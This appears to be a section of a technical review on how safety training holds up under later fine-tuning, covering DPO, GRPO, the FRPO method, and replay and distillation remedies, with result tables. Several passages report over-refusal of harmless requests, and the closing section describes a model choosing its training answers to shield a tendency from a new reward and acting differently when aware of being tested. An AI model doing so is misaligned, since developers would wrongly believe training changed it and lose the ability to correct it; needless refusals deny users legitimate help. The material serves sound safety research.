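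| Study | Later training | Models | Test of safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut | DPO for helpfulness | Four, 7–14B | Careful use of tools | 84% of the gain persisted |
| Bhandari and colleagues, first dataset | DPO for helpfulness | Llama 3.1 8B | Shift towards the safer of two answers | Fell from 67.0% to 61.4% of pairs |
| Bhandari and colleagues, second dataset | DPO for helpfulness | Llama 3.1 8B | The same | 95.6% before, 95.9% after |
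| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Supervised, three other tasks | Mistral 7B | Compliance with harmful requests | Rose from 52.1% to 68.7% |
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Supervised, three other tasks | Llama 3 8B | The same | Rose from 5.8% to 33.5% |
| Sabbaghi and colleagues | GRPO for helpfulness | Mistral 7B, several versions | Harmfulness of answers | Safety fell in every version |

The training method cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO eroded safety on one dataset but not on another. Bhandari and colleagues point to the first stage, harmlessness training, which had shifted the model's preferences about 15 times as far on the second dataset as on the first. They also found that the gradients of the two objectives were almost perpendicular, so the later training did not work directly against the earlier training.

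RL's Razor concerned unrelated skills, so the fall in safety after GRPO does not contradict it. In the experiment by Sabbaghi and colleagues, the helpfulness reward led the models to write longer answers. Their answers to harmful requests also became more detailed, which the old reward would have penalised.

The definition of safe behaviour may matter most. In the supervised study, the models also became less likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama's refusal rate on a hard set of these fell from 72.4% to 12.3%, so what it lost was largely a general tendency to refuse. To be safe, Plaut's agents mostly had to check facts or ask a question, which conflicts less with being helpful. Plaut suggests that safe behaviour persisted because of a similar overlap between the two aims. Tool use alone does not explain the persistence, since Plaut cites earlier work in which helpfulness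 training weakened search agents' refusals. No study here applies all three training methods to the same safety-trained model and runs the same tests, so their separate effects remain unclear.

### Preparing a model for later training

Most remedies for forgetting apply during the later training, and a developer who skips them loses the protection. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead change the first stage. Their method, fine-tuning robust policy optimisation (FRPO), looks for a policy that keeps a high reward even after the worst change that later training could plausibly make:

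$$\max_\pi\ \Big\{ \min_{Q:\ \mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[r(y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}) \Big\}$$

$Q$ is a policy that later training might produce, and $\rho$ limits its average distance from $\pi$ on the first stage's prompts. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the model from before this stage.

Suppose one policy always earns 0.9, while another earns 1 on 95% of its responses and 0 on the rest. Ordinary training would select the second because its average is higher, at 0.95. But a later change with a divergence of 0.3 could raise its failure rate from 5% to about 29%, which would cut its average to 0.71. A change of the same size cannot lower the first policy's average, because all of its responses earn 0.9.

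The inner minimisation has an exact solution, which turns the first term, for each prompt, into

$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-r(y)/\lambda}\big]$$

A smaller $\lambda$ guards against larger changes. The steady policy scores 0.90 at any $\lambda$. The riskier one scores 0.94 at $\lambda = 2$ and 0.58 at $\lambda = 0.2$, so the steady policy is better only at the smaller value. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the expression approaches the ordinary average reward.

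Training takes no more computation than GRPO:

1. The model writes a group of eight responses to each prompt, and the method subtracts the group's average reward to get $A_i$ for each response.
2. It gives response $i$ the weight $\lambda\big(1 - e^{-A_i/\lambda}/m\big)$, where $m$ is the group's average of $e^{-A_j/\lambda}$.
3. It makes responses with positive weights more likely and the others less likely, within the usual limits on the size of an update.

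(A further correction reduces the bias that comes from using small groups.)

GRPO gives each failure a weight of −0.5 when half the responses to a prompt fail, and −0.875 when one in eight fails. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the weights under FRPO are about −0.20 and −1.33. FRPO therefore weights the rare failure nearly seven times as heavily as the common one, while GRPO weights it less than twice as heavily. Ordinary training tends to leave rare failures in place, and later training can then amplify them.

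Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen models for safety with either FRPO or GRPO, then fine-tuned them on general instructions or school maths. The FRPO models kept higher refusal rates on harmful requests. Mistral scored 56.2% on the maths problems after FRPO and 55.5% after GRPO, so the higher refusal rates were not due to learning less from the fine-tuning.

The largest effect came in a test without safety training. Two models, one trained with GRPO and the other with FRPO, both scored 73.0% on a set of competition maths problems and then learned to write code from examples. The GRPO model's maths score fell to 42.3% and the FRPO model's to 64.5%, while their coding scores were almost the same. The test used $\lambda = 2$ because rewards in maths varied about ten times as much as in safety training.

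When the later stage was reinforcement learning for helpfulness, a smaller $\lambda$ preserved more safety but made the model slightly less helpful. The method assumes that later training stays close to the first policy, which may not hold if the new reward is strong. The method may also make deliberate corrections harder. If a developer later decides that a rejected kind of answer was right, the model will almost never give that answer, so the new reward will have few examples to reinforce.

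### Replaying safe answers

A developer who controls the later training stage can mix in old safety examples. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats safety as the first task and a customer's data as the second, then tests standard remedies for forgetting. Dark experience replay did best. It stores safety prompts with the safe model's raw scores for each possible token, and trains the model to keep matching those scores.

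Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separate this matching, called distillation, from ordinary replay, which trains the model on stored answers. They added 500 examples to the 5,000 for each new task. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal and 150 paired a harmless one with a helpful answer. The table shows averages over three task orders:

| Training | Mistral: complies with harmful requests | Mistral: refuses harmless requests | Llama: complies with harmful requests | Llama: refuses harmless requests |
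|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new tasks | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With stored answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Distillation keeps the model close to where it started, so it also preserves the model's faults. Mistral still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests. Stored answers made both models much safer than before, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the harmless requests, which were chosen to sound dangerous. Scores on the new tasks were similar throughout, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed both problems. On Mistral, a buffer with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests reduced excessive refusals by 11 to 15 percentage points in two task orders but slightly increased harmful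 compliance.

All of this later training was supervised, and automated judges scored the answers. If the training had used a new reward instead of new examples, the same buffer would still be valid as long as the safety rules stayed the same. If the rules changed, the stored refusals would become outdated, like the old rewards in a robot's replay buffer.

### Models that reason about their own training

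Reinforcement learning can correct only behaviour that appears during training. If every response in a group earns the same reward, GRPO makes no change to the model apart from the effect of any separate penalty. A model that chose its training answers for their later effects could therefore keep a tendency that the new reward would otherwise have removed. OpenAI lists such behaviour as a risk of greater situational awareness in future models, and says awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

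A model that reasoned this way might protect a goal its developers wanted it to keep, but it could also protect a flawed one. The developers would then see the right answers during training and could wrongly conclude that the new reward had changed the model. OpenAI is studying situational awareness in current models to learn how these behaviours emerge and how to reduce them before they matter more in stronger models.
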